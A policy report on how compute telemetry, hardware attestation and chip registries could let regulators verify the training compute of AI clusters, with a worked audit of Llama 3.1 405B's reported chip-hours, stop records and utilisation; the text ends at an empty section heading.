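# Compute telemetry for AI training clusters: what can be reported to a regulator, how secrets are protected, and how outside auditors could check it

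## What a training cluster records and what a regulator might ask

Compute telemetry is the readings that computing hardware and its management software automatically produce about their own state, including each chip's identity, how busy it is, how much power it draws, and when a job on it fails. Engineers collect these readings to find faults and to send bills. Policy researchers would also like to use them to tell a government how much computation went into an AI model.

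Reporting computation to a regulator is plausible because training clusters are so large. Companies train the largest models on thousands of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI, most often graphics processing units, or GPUs), joined by a fast network into a training cluster. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because a big installation is hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and the amount of computation can be measured. Some rules already impose duties based on that amount, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. But when Ansari (2026) examined the European, American and British arrangements in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, he found that they all relied on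 figures developers report about themselves and had no independent technical means of checking them.

### Training, inference and machines in step

A model of this sort is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, it works back through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. A large run repeats both passes over trillions of tokens. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request, which uses only forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged.

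A large training run would take one accelerator chip centuries, so developers divide the work among groups of chips. Each group handles its own share of the batch, and often its own slice of the model. At the end of every step, the groups exchange results over the network so that all start the next step from the same weights. This matters for record keeping because every chip waits for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop thousands at once. The job then restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on what cloud companies could contribute to AI regulation, lists the outward signs of a frontier run in that year: tens of thousands of accelerators at fairly constant utilisation, regular patterns of traffic among the machines, and little traffic with the outside.

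For inference, the four large vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews all return counts of input and output tokens with each request and bill by those counts. Training has no customer billed this way, so the closest equivalent is the chip-hour, which is one accelerator in use or allocated for one hour.

### Where the records come from

Early in 2026, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues collected readings once a second for 31 days from 756 GPUs in an academic cluster (*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, 2026). The data fields they recorded cover most of the layers below, and storage logs and building meters cover the rest.

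| Layer | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Activity of the arithmetic units and memory, clock speed, power, serial number, error codes | The program that caused the activity |
| Host machine | Processor and memory use | What the accelerators did |
| Network | Bytes moved between chips, between machines and to the outside | The content |
| Scheduler | Which job held which machines, when, and how it ended | The model, and the tokens it processed |
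| Storage | Reading of training data, writing of checkpoints | The arithmetic in between |
| Power meters | Electricity per machine, rack or building | What the electricity was for |

Chip counters give the most detailed data but are the easiest to misread. NVIDIA's monitoring tool takes a reading every second by default. NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation describes each reading as an average over the interval that isn't linked to the code running at the time. A processing unit counts as active even while it waits for data from memory. A reading of 20 percent for the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI, could mean that a fifth of them ran at full rate or that all of them ran at a fifth of their full rate.

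The scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, records whose work each machine was doing, which the counters do not. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) describes three sets of records on a supercomputer called Polaris. One lists the jobs with their users, projects and times, another maps each job to the machines it ran on, and the third holds chip readings taken every five seconds. An outsider needs to combine them, because none is much use alone. Lei and colleagues did the same kind of matching, using timestamps and allocation records to assign each second of each GPU's time to a named job. The compressed logs took up 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day. At that rate, a cluster of 2,000 servers with eight accelerators each, or 16,000 in total, would produce at most 200 gigabytes a day, so storage is not a major obstacle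 to keeping the records for years.

Scheduler records can also omit which model a job ran. *OmniPilot* (2026), a paper on a tool that advises people on running language models on shared GPUs, searched 500,000 job records but could identify only 903 that resembled vLLM, a common program for serving language models. This was because the database recorded utilisation and exit state but not the model, its number format or its speed in tokens. Users' job scripts might have provided more detail, but the study did not examine them, for privacy reasons.

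### Utilisation, identity and interruptions

A regulator would ask how much compute a run used, which machines it ran on, what kind of work it was, and whether the account has gaps. The readings relevant to these questions fall into three groups.

Utilisation readings and chip-hours together indicate how much computation a cluster performed. Power draw is a rough substitute that anyone can meter. Lei and colleagues found that a GPU can stay at high power when a program is loaded but almost nothing is happening. One chip drew about 110 watts in that state and about 35 watts once the program had ended. Across the cluster they studied, such intervals made up 19.7 percent of the time jobs were running and 10.7 percent of the energy.

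The second family is hardware identity. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists the board's serial number, a unique device identifier, and an identifier for the group of interconnected chips to which the GPU belongs. A regulator can use these to count distinct machines and notice if one chip appears in two reports. The tool outputs them as plain text, which anyone can copy. Signed versions, discussed in a later section, are meant to fix this weakness.

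The third family, interruptions, consists of error codes from the chips, exit states from the scheduler and the restarts that follow. If 10,000 accelerators show no work for six hours, a record of a hardware fault and a restart from a checkpoint would explain the pause. Without such a record, a regulator could not rule out that the operator had lent the chips to another project. Interruptions also help show which chips work together, because the chips in a training job run in step, so those that stop and resume together probably belong to the same job.

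No single family of readings shows what kind of work a cluster is doing. Researchers infer it from patterns across several readings, which is called workload classification. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests this approach against operators who try to deceive the classifier.

Gaps in the records are a problem even when nobody has anything to hide. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses 2021 records from a cluster at MIT to compare the number of GPUs with readings to the number the scheduler had allocated. The two matched in the typical minute, and in nine minutes out of ten the readings covered at least 86 percent of the allocated GPUs. The comparison worked only after correcting a five-hour discrepancy between clocks. GPUs without a job left no readings, so the paper assumes that each drew 40 watts. Lei and colleagues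 let users of their research project opt out of collection altogether, which would defeat the purpose of reporting to a regulator.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of accelerators, L the time in seconds, H the peak FLOP per second of one accelerator, and U the average utilisation as a share of that peak. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

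The architecture-based method ignores the machines and counts the arithmetic that the model needs. For large dense language models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, it comes down to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. In the forward pass each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass costs about twice as much, so the total is 2 + 4. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, and P must then be the part in use, so an outsider would need to know something of the design as well.

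The two formulas expose different secrets. One uses parameter count and token count, which describe the product itself, and makers of leading closed models seldom publish either. In the hardware formula, H is on the chip's data sheet, and N and L are on the invoice if the developer rents the chips. A regulator could apply the hardware formula without access to the model, because its inputs don't include weights, code or training data. But if the inputs were disclosed, a rival could still use the chip numbers and dates to work out what a run cost and when it ended, and use the utilisation to judge how good the engineers are.

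Utilisation is also the difficult term to measure. The formula uses model FLOP utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic that goes into calculations the model needs. Developers usually work it out from tokens per second and parameter count, which amounts to using the second formula. An outsider without those numbers has to use chip counters, which measure something slightly different. In a demonstration in NVIDIA's documentation, an A100 chip under artificial load showed tensor-core activity of about 93 percent while performing roughly 253 trillion FLOP per second, or 84 percent of the 300 trillion that the European Commission takes as the chip's peak. Counters also count work that a developer repeats to save memory, which the Commission lets developers leave out. Both effects push a counter-based estimate upwards.

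Even the peak speed on a chip's data sheet can introduce error into a compute estimate. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. With the Commission's peak for the H100, those figures give about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. To get 10²⁶, the peak would have to be about 630 trillion operations per second. The peak depends on the version of the chip and on the number format (halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles it), so a report that does not state both is hard to check. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 percent, and the choice of peak alone could produce an error that large.

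If utilisation is unknown, N × L × H still gives an upper limit on the compute used, since no chip exceeds its peak. A regulator with both sets of inputs can divide 6 × P × D by that limit to get the utilisation that the developer's account implies. This can't exceed 1, and a value far below what similar clusters achieve suggests that the chips were also doing other work.

Neither formula determines which chip-hours to count toward a model. The European Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, even though this work is inference. It excludes exploratory experiments that contributed only to the researchers' knowledge, but many of these are training runs. Telemetry cannot distinguish the compute that counts from the compute that doesn't, so the developer has to declare what each job was for.

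### Who could falsify the readings

Two parties with very different powers might misreport: the tenant, who rents accelerators, and the operator, who owns and runs the hardware.

A tenant can give a false name, misdescribe the job, or split a run among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that customers can hardly alter billing records, and that they could disguise their work from chip and network readings only by changing how it runs, which would probably slow it down. Tenants mostly have no access to the readings themselves. On the Perlmutter supercomputer, only the computing centre's staff can collect system-wide telemetry, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025). SchedMD's documentation for its widely used scheduler, Slurm, describes a default that shows ordinary users only their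 own jobs. The protection is weaker when a tenant rents whole machines with administrator rights, because the tenant then controls the chip counters on those machines and the provider has to rely on billing, network and power data.

An operator has none of these obstacles, because its own software reads the counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes two simple frauds this makes possible. The operator can report values that nobody measured, or replay the readings of a permitted job while a hidden one runs. An even simpler fraud is to pause the collection of NVIDIA's profiling metrics, which an administrator can do with a single command. The tool then returns blanks. Engineers also pause collection for good reasons, because other diagnostic tools need the same counters, so a blank alone does not prove fraud. Ansari considers existing counters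 the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary, because they were designed for debugging. The threat is greatest where a developer owns its data centres, because the tenant and the operator are then the same company.

### Four grades of evidence

It follows that the same number deserves more or less trust depending on how it reached the regulator. Four grades cover the cases in this report:

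1. A *self-report* is the developer's own figure.
2. A *provider report* comes from the separate company that rents out the hardware, which draws on its billing, scheduler and network records.
3. A *hardware-signed reading* carries a signature from a key inside the device, so that the recipient can tell which device signed it and whether anyone changed it afterwards.
4. An *auditor's own measurement* comes from an instrument that the auditor installed or inspected, such as a power meter or a tap on the network cables.

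Higher-grade readings are harder to fake, but not necessarily more informative. A developer's private log contains far more detail than any power meter's readings. If ordinary software fetches a value and then asks the chip to sign it, the operator can supply a false value and still get a valid signature. A single estimate can also combine readings of different grades. A cloud company could vouch today for the number of chips and the hours, while utilisation might still rest on the developer's word.

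Readiness falls unevenly as the grade rises. Ansari rates provider records as deployable now, and power monitoring too if the aim is only coarse detection. Metering built into the chip still needs research, and he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips carry it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked at built-in chip features alongside external taps and sensors, and expected determined states to get around both until much more engineering is done. They also separate checking declared uses of compute from finding undeclared ones. Better readings help find undeclared work inside a known data centre, but an unlisted data centre sends no readings, so there the researchers look to whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

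## Reading one large training run from its utilisation and interruption records

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024, is a good worked example because Meta published unusually full records of its training. The company's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the number of chips, the utilisation in each phase and a table of the reasons the job stopped. Meta's model card, which Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* reproduces, adds the chip-hours. The run used up to 16,384 H100s. Meta has since used 100,000 GPUs to pre-train the next generation, Llama 4, according to the engineering conference @Scale, but the same calculations apply to a larger cluster. All the figures come from Meta, so they are self-reports, the lowest of the four grades of evidence.

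### 466 stops in 54 days

Meta's paper covers 54 days of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The job stopped 466 times in that period. Meta planned 47 of the stops, for firmware upgrades or for changes to the configuration or the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, which comes to one about every three hours. Meta sorted them into 18 causes, which fall into six groups:

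| Cause of the unexpected stop | Stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software and other dependencies | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 | 8% |
| Other parts of the machines | 21 | 5% |
| Unexplained communication timeouts | 7 | 2% |

The shares in the table come from the counts, and one of them differs from the share in Meta's paper. The paper's counts add up to 419 unexpected stops, of which 148 were for faulty GPUs. That is 35.3 percent, but the paper prints 30.1 percent. Its total for all GPU problems, 58.7 percent, is therefore too low as well. The error is harmless, but a regulator could catch one like it with simple addition.

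Meta reports that more than 90 percent of elapsed time went into useful training, a share it calls effective training time. At most 130 of the 1,296 hours were therefore lost, an average of less than 17 minutes for each of the 466 stops. Automation handled nearly all the stops, and only three needed significant manual work. A six-hour gap would stand out in a cluster like this.

### Failure rates since 2024

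Failure rates published since then vary too much for a regulator to spot a false report by its number of failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with a calculated 3.8 for the Llama run, and its effective training time was 95 to 97 percent. The causes also changed, with faulty GPU compute falling to 7 percent of interruptions and devices on the servers' internal bus, such as storage drives, rising from almost nothing to 18 percent.

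Other companies' figures vary just as widely. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults, cites a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives 99 percent effective uptime for a cluster of thousands of GPUs, after engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. The failure rate can also change within a single cluster. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a sevenfold variation over time among 16,000 A100s. New hardware can change the rate too. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s.

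Failures also do not grow in proportion to the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that a 1,024-GPU job at Meta ran for 7.9 hours on average before a failure, while the Llama job, with sixteen times as many chips, ran for 2.7 hours, so its failure rate was only about three times as high. At the largest scale, failures may instead grow faster than the number of chips. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, whereas scaling up the rate of their 32,000-GPU job in proportion would give one about every 50 minutes. An odd failure count is therefore a reason to ask for the underlying logs, but little more.

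### The regulator's sum

The model card lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the 405B model, and Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, another copy of the card, has the same figure. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, as Meta's utilisation figures assume. The most that those chip-hours could have supplied is therefore

30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

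Meta puts the training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the architecture-based formula (6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens). Dividing that by the maximum gives an average utilisation of about 35 percent. Meta reports higher utilisation: 43 percent on 8,192 chips, 41 percent on 16,384, and 38 percent when training on very long texts.

The gap looks larger in chip-hours. In the main configuration each chip did 400 trillion FLOP per second, and at that rate the whole calculation would take 26.4 million chip-hours. The card reports 4.4 million more. That difference is about three times the 1.46 million chip-hours used to train the smallest model in the family, which has 8 billion parameters.

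Downtime explains much of the gap. If only 90 percent of the time was effective, the run needed 29.3 million chip-hours, which leaves 1.5 million unexplained. Much of the rest may come from the formula, which omits part of the arithmetic in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. NVIDIA's published speed test for this model counts attention in full, which gives about 9 percent more FLOP and raises the implied utilisation to about 38 percent. If Meta's 400 trillion figure also counts attention, the run needs 28.7 million chip-hours, or 93 percent of the model card's total. That fits Meta's claim of more than 90 percent effective time and leaves no chip-hours unexplained.

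So the published account can be made to close. But several other explanations fit the same totals, and separating them takes further records:

| Possible explanation of the gap | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| Restarts and waiting | Scheduler log with the beginning and end of every stop |
| Attention missing from the formula | The model's dimensions and the length of its training texts |
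| Phases with lower utilisation | Dated log of step times and of chips in use |
| Slow machines or a congested network | Step times for each machine, and network counters |
| Work repeated after a failure | Times and step numbers of the checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning or evaluation inside the card's total | List of the jobs that make up the total |
| Another job on the same chips | Chip identities matched to jobs, hour by hour |

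The card leaves unclear whether its figure includes fine-tuning, because it defines the figure only as the "total GPU time required for training each model". Slowdowns are harder to measure than interruptions, because a job that slows but keeps running has no stop to log. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by congestion. *TrainMover* cites a study in which network problems slowed 40 to 50 percent of large training jobs, by 15 to 35 percent on average.

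Even if the calculated total matches the reported chip-hours, the operator could have run another job on the same chips, because it also supplied the utilisation figure and could have understated it. In NVIDIA's test, 2,304 H100s trained the 405B model at 54 percent utilisation. An operator who achieved that rate with 90 percent effective time would need about 23.8 million chip-hours for Meta's full run. If it reported Meta's lower utilisation instead, it would have about 7 million chip-hours left for other work, as many as the model card lists for the whole 70-billion-parameter model. Nothing suggests that Meta had these spare chip-hours. NVIDIA's test lasted only 50 steps, used synthetic data and ran on a seventh of the chips, all of which make high utilisation easier.

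A developer could also hide computation through its choice of number format. With 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak doubles to 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, and NVIDIA's test processed 58 percent more tokens per second on the same chips. The maximum of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore holds only if all the work used 16-bit numbers.

### What the stops reveal

Chips that stop and restart together even once probably belong to the same job, and 466 shared stops in 54 days make that almost certain. Two unrelated jobs might stop together when a building loses power, but not that many times. A regulator who has the stop and restart times can estimate the size of a run without relying on the developer's description.

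The group changes slightly over time because operators replace broken machines. How often they do so varies. *Leto* cites 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware was enough to recover from 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of a 256-GPU job in which it was enough for 73 percent. A record of the chips' identities at each restart would let a regulator track these changes and see where the removed machines went.

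Restarts also show how a job saves its work. Meta's paper describes checkpoints as short bursts of writing that saturated the storage system, with each GPU saving between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes. After a failure, the job repeats the work done since the last checkpoint. The bursts, the failure and the resumed step number therefore have to agree, which makes it harder to fake a log than a total. *L4* (2025), a possible source on how engineers read such logs, found that 74.1 percent of failures came during iterative training, when there is progress to lose.

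An auditor could check the times of some events in a training log against electricity meter readings. Meta saw its data centre's power draw change by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs waited for a checkpoint, or when the job started or stopped. Throughput also varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because midday heat affected the chips' clock speeds. An operator who passed off an old log as new would therefore also need its throughput to fit the weather on the new dates.

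### Accounting for the downtime

Reported downtime in a run like Meta's could cover up to about 2.1 million chip-hours of undeclared work, which again is more than the 8-billion-parameter model needed. The 54-day period contained about 21 million chip-hours if all 16,384 chips were assigned throughout, and Meta's effective-time figure allows at most a tenth of that to be downtime. A hidden job could do little in real gaps of a quarter of an hour. It would be easier for the operator to invent one long repair, or to list a few hundred machines as broken while using them for something else.

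Chips can also move to other work for ordinary reasons. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) describes Google jobs that save a checkpoint and exit when a higher-priority job needs the machines, then restart elsewhere. The interrupted job's log shows the stop and restart, but what the first machines did next appears only in another job's log. A regulator therefore needs a continuous history of each machine for compute accounting, which checks declared uses against all the chip-hours a cluster could supply.

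Meta's published records do not cover the whole run or the whole cluster. The run's 30.84 million chip-hours would take 78 days on 16,384 chips, so the 54-day table leaves out a good part of it. The cluster had 24,000 GPUs, of which pre-training used at most 16,000, according to a footnote in the paper. The other 8,000 could have supplied more than 10 million chip-hours in those 54 days, and no record of the 405B run would show what they were used for.

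Logs kept in good faith also have gaps. *Mycroft* describes "gray failures", in which training halts without an obvious alert and chips may sit idle until somebody notices. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pre-training on 504 GPUs, counts only failures for which the GPU driver logs a numeric fault code, since the rest would need separate monitoring. A chip can also return wrong results without any error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini's training. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines, and some investigations took several days. A regulator should expect some causes to be reported late or revised, and would learn more from a log that shows its corrections than from one with no unknowns.

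### Abilities and purpose

None of these records shows what the model can do. During the run, Meta raised the share of non-English text, added more mathematical data and brought in newer web pages. A log might show a planned stop for a dataset update, but not what data the model was trained on afterwards. Small changes to the data can matter a great deal. When Meta included the training questions from a school mathematics test in the last stage of pre-training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the validation questions rose by 24 percent. The effect on the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. Utilisation readings would have been much the same without those questions.

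A regulator also can't tell the purpose of a run from these records. Training a network of the same size on protein sequences would keep the chips about as busy, and they would break down about as often. To learn the purpose, the regulator has to rely on the developer's declaration, on documents and staff, or on tests of the finished model.

### Reinforcement learning

These signs are easiest to read in pre-training, because thousands of chips do the same thing for weeks. Reinforcement learning, which developers use later to improve a model's answers, is harder to read because it mixes training with inference. The model generates many answers to a task, which is inference, then a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The machines generating answers need not exchange results after every step, so one can fail while the others keep running,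 and shared stops no longer identify every machine in the job. An operator could also move machines back and forth between generating answers for training and serving customers.

Meta avoided the more complex kinds of reinforcement learning for Llama 3, but it used a simpler related method, rejection sampling, which illustrates how arithmetic divides between generating answers and training on them. The model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a second model selected the best one for training. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one. If the answers are equally long and the model trains once on the selected answer, generating them all takes roughly three to ten times as much arithmetic as the training. A regulator who looked only for chips working in step would therefore miss the larger part of the work, as would one who applied the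 architecture-based formula to the training tokens alone.

### Training across several buildings

Meta's newer method for very large clusters weakens the evidence from shared stops even in pre-training. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, divided into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a full copy of the model. When they shut down one group, the other 11 continued after a pause, and the failed group rejoined later. A regulator who saw only the restarts might count 12 jobs of 8,192 chips. A returning group copies the model's current state from the other groups, so the storage logs contain less of the recovery. The cluster also has a power smoother, which prevents abrupt changes in consumption that an electricity meter would otherwise record.

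Some signs of a single job remain. All the groups stalled for about three minutes after the failure, and for about another 100 seconds when the missing group came back. The engineers expect to halve the first stall. The groups also exchange results at every step, about every 20 seconds, which produces regular bursts of traffic between the buildings. A regulator could use that traffic to connect the groups if one operator reported on all four buildings. If different companies ran them, each would see only its own chips and its own end of the connection.

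The method also changes what result is normal in the regulator's calculation. At this scale, Salpekar and colleagues put effective training time at 44 percent with the old method, where every chip has to restart together. From one short experiment, they estimate 80 percent with the new method, which uses separate groups. The chips ran at about 45 percent of their peak while training, so the average over all chip-hours would be about 20 percent with the old method and 36 percent with the new one. A regulator who took Llama's 35 percent as the norm could wrongly suspect an honest operator using the old method of hiding more than two-fifths of its work.

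## Proving which chips are in a cluster

A utilisation figure covers only the chips on a given list, and in the Llama example Meta supplied the list. Suppose another operator owns 20,000 H100s but declares only 16,000, which run at 40 percent of their peak. Every reading from those 16,000 could be accurate. At the same utilisation, the other 4,000 would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, exceeding the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which European law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

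The type of chip matters too. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 396 trillion FLOP per second and an A100 about 120 trillion, so an operator who passed off H100s as A100s could hide about 70 percent of the H100s' computation. A regulator therefore needs to know that the listed chips are what the operator claims and that the list is complete.

### Purchase records, registries and inspections

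Invoices and serial numbers are the easiest evidence to obtain, but also the easiest to get around. An invoice shows that a company bought chips, but not where they are a year later. Since anyone can copy a serial number, an operator can keep reporting a chip that has been moved elsewhere. Customs records have the advantage of coming from someone other than the operator. Ansari rates trade data analysis as usable now, and cites work that used it to find intermediary countries through which buyers evade export controls. Such data can reveal a suspicious flow of chips, but not which data centre they ended up in.

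A chip registry would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record where it went, from the factory to the scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A regulator could then look up how many chips a company should have, and would notice the 4,000 missing from the list above. Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips as of 2023, which also helps. But somebody has to report every resale and every broken board, and a chip listed as scrapped may still be running. Researchers have also proposed identifying chips by tiny manufacturing irregularities, which are harder to copy than a number, but Ansari says the technique needs more work on security and feasibility.

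Inspectors can visit the site and count the chips. Ansari rates inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Sampling reduces the labour. If 1 percent of the boards in a large cluster don't match the list, a random check of 300 boards has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But inspectors have to search the whole site to find chips that aren't on the list. Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring. The scale's developers say that its highest levels are not yet feasible.

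### One attestation exchange

Attestation solves the copying problem because it relies on a secret key that stays inside the chip. According to Ansari, the H100 has the basic parts: NVIDIA fuses keys onto the GPU at manufacture, the chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and it can produce signed reports about its state. An exchange between a regulator and one chip would go like this:

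1. The regulator sends a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware and settings, and signs the fingerprint and the challenge together with its secret key.
3. The regulator receives the signed report along with a certificate, in which NVIDIA vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The regulator checks both signatures, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprint with NVIDIA's reference values for approved firmware.

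An operator who has copied only a chip's serial number can't answer the regulator's challenge, because that requires the chip's key. Replaying yesterday's report also fails, because it contains yesterday's challenge. If the regulator challenges every chip in the cluster, one chip can't pass for two, because both replies would use the same key.

A successful attestation exchange proves that at least a certain number of genuine chips exist. It can't establish the maximum number, because an operator can keep chips out of the count by never enrolling them. The upper limit on compute, N × L × H, requires that maximum as N, so a regulator still needs a registry or an inspection, even though attestation is stronger proof for each individual chip.

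Researchers have shown physical attacks on attestation, which is one reason why others are working on designs that trust no chip at all.

### Location from signal delay

A genuine chip can also answer from the wrong building. To catch this, a verifier can time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signed reply arrives after a time t, the chip's distance d from the server that sent the challenge is at most

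d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres and can't be in China. Timings from several servers narrow the area further. Slow cables and busy networks only lengthen t, so they can make a nearby chip look distant but never the reverse.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) repeats from another outlet. An unexplained delay of a fifth of a millisecond is enough to cause an error that large. The method therefore can't tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also can't show who is using a chip, so a company in China could rent one in Malaysia over the internet without affecting the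 result.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The timing of a reply is evidence of a chip's location only if the key inside the chip signs the reply. If the host computer can answer by itself, an operator could leave the computer in Singapore and ship the chips elsewhere.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

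NVIDIA already offers a service, Fleet Intelligence, that does some of this. According to NVIDIA's technical introduction, customers install a program on their servers that streams readings to NVIDIA's cloud, including power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, error codes, and driver and firmware versions. Customers can also produce reports on downtime. The service therefore brings together the three kinds of reading that a regulator would want (utilisation, identity and interruptions), though NVIDIA designed it to help customers keep their chips running.

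Once a day, or on demand, the program also obtains signed measurements from each GPU. An NVIDIA server compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. This attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newer generations, so a cluster of H100s like the one that trained Llama 3.1 would get only the monitoring. NVIDIA's introduction does not mention a fresh challenge, so it is unclear how the service would detect a replayed report. It also describes signatures on firmware and configuration but none on utilisation readings. Under the four grades of evidence, the chip's identity can therefore be a hardware-signed reading, but its utilisation reading still depends on the operator's own machine.

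How the service finds a chip's location is less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server telemetry and communication delays. NVIDIA's introduction refers only to "compute zones", groups of machines that customers have enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, and does not mention measuring delays. An auditor would need to find out whether NVIDIA measures the location or accepts what the customer declares.

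NVIDIA first announced the service as opt-in software that customers would install themselves, and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that optional software may do little against smugglers. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said that it would require the service for neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States. It announced no such requirement for American companies, or for developers that run clusters only for themselves.

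Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, by NVIDIA's count, about six times as many as the Llama 3.1 training run used. NVIDIA says the service lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or whether the agency will receive data outside audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has disclosed no penalty for refusing.

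### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would legally require checks on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that it could reliably tell whether someone had diverted them. The department would choose the mechanism, such as estimating a chip's location from signal delay or periodic on-site audits. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026).

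On 4 December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. The Senate had already put it into its version of the annual defence bill, The Korea Times reported in November in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the act needed to be included in the final version, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to publish that version and vote on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

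The act would help only a little with compute reporting. It covers chips sent abroad, so it wouldn't apply to a training cluster in Texas. A location check might also show that a chip is in the right country without showing which cluster it belongs to. Rehman, who says the post is not deeply researched, makes the good point that "periodic" audits don't have to be surprise visits, and an operator who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive.

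### Objections from chipmakers and privacy critics

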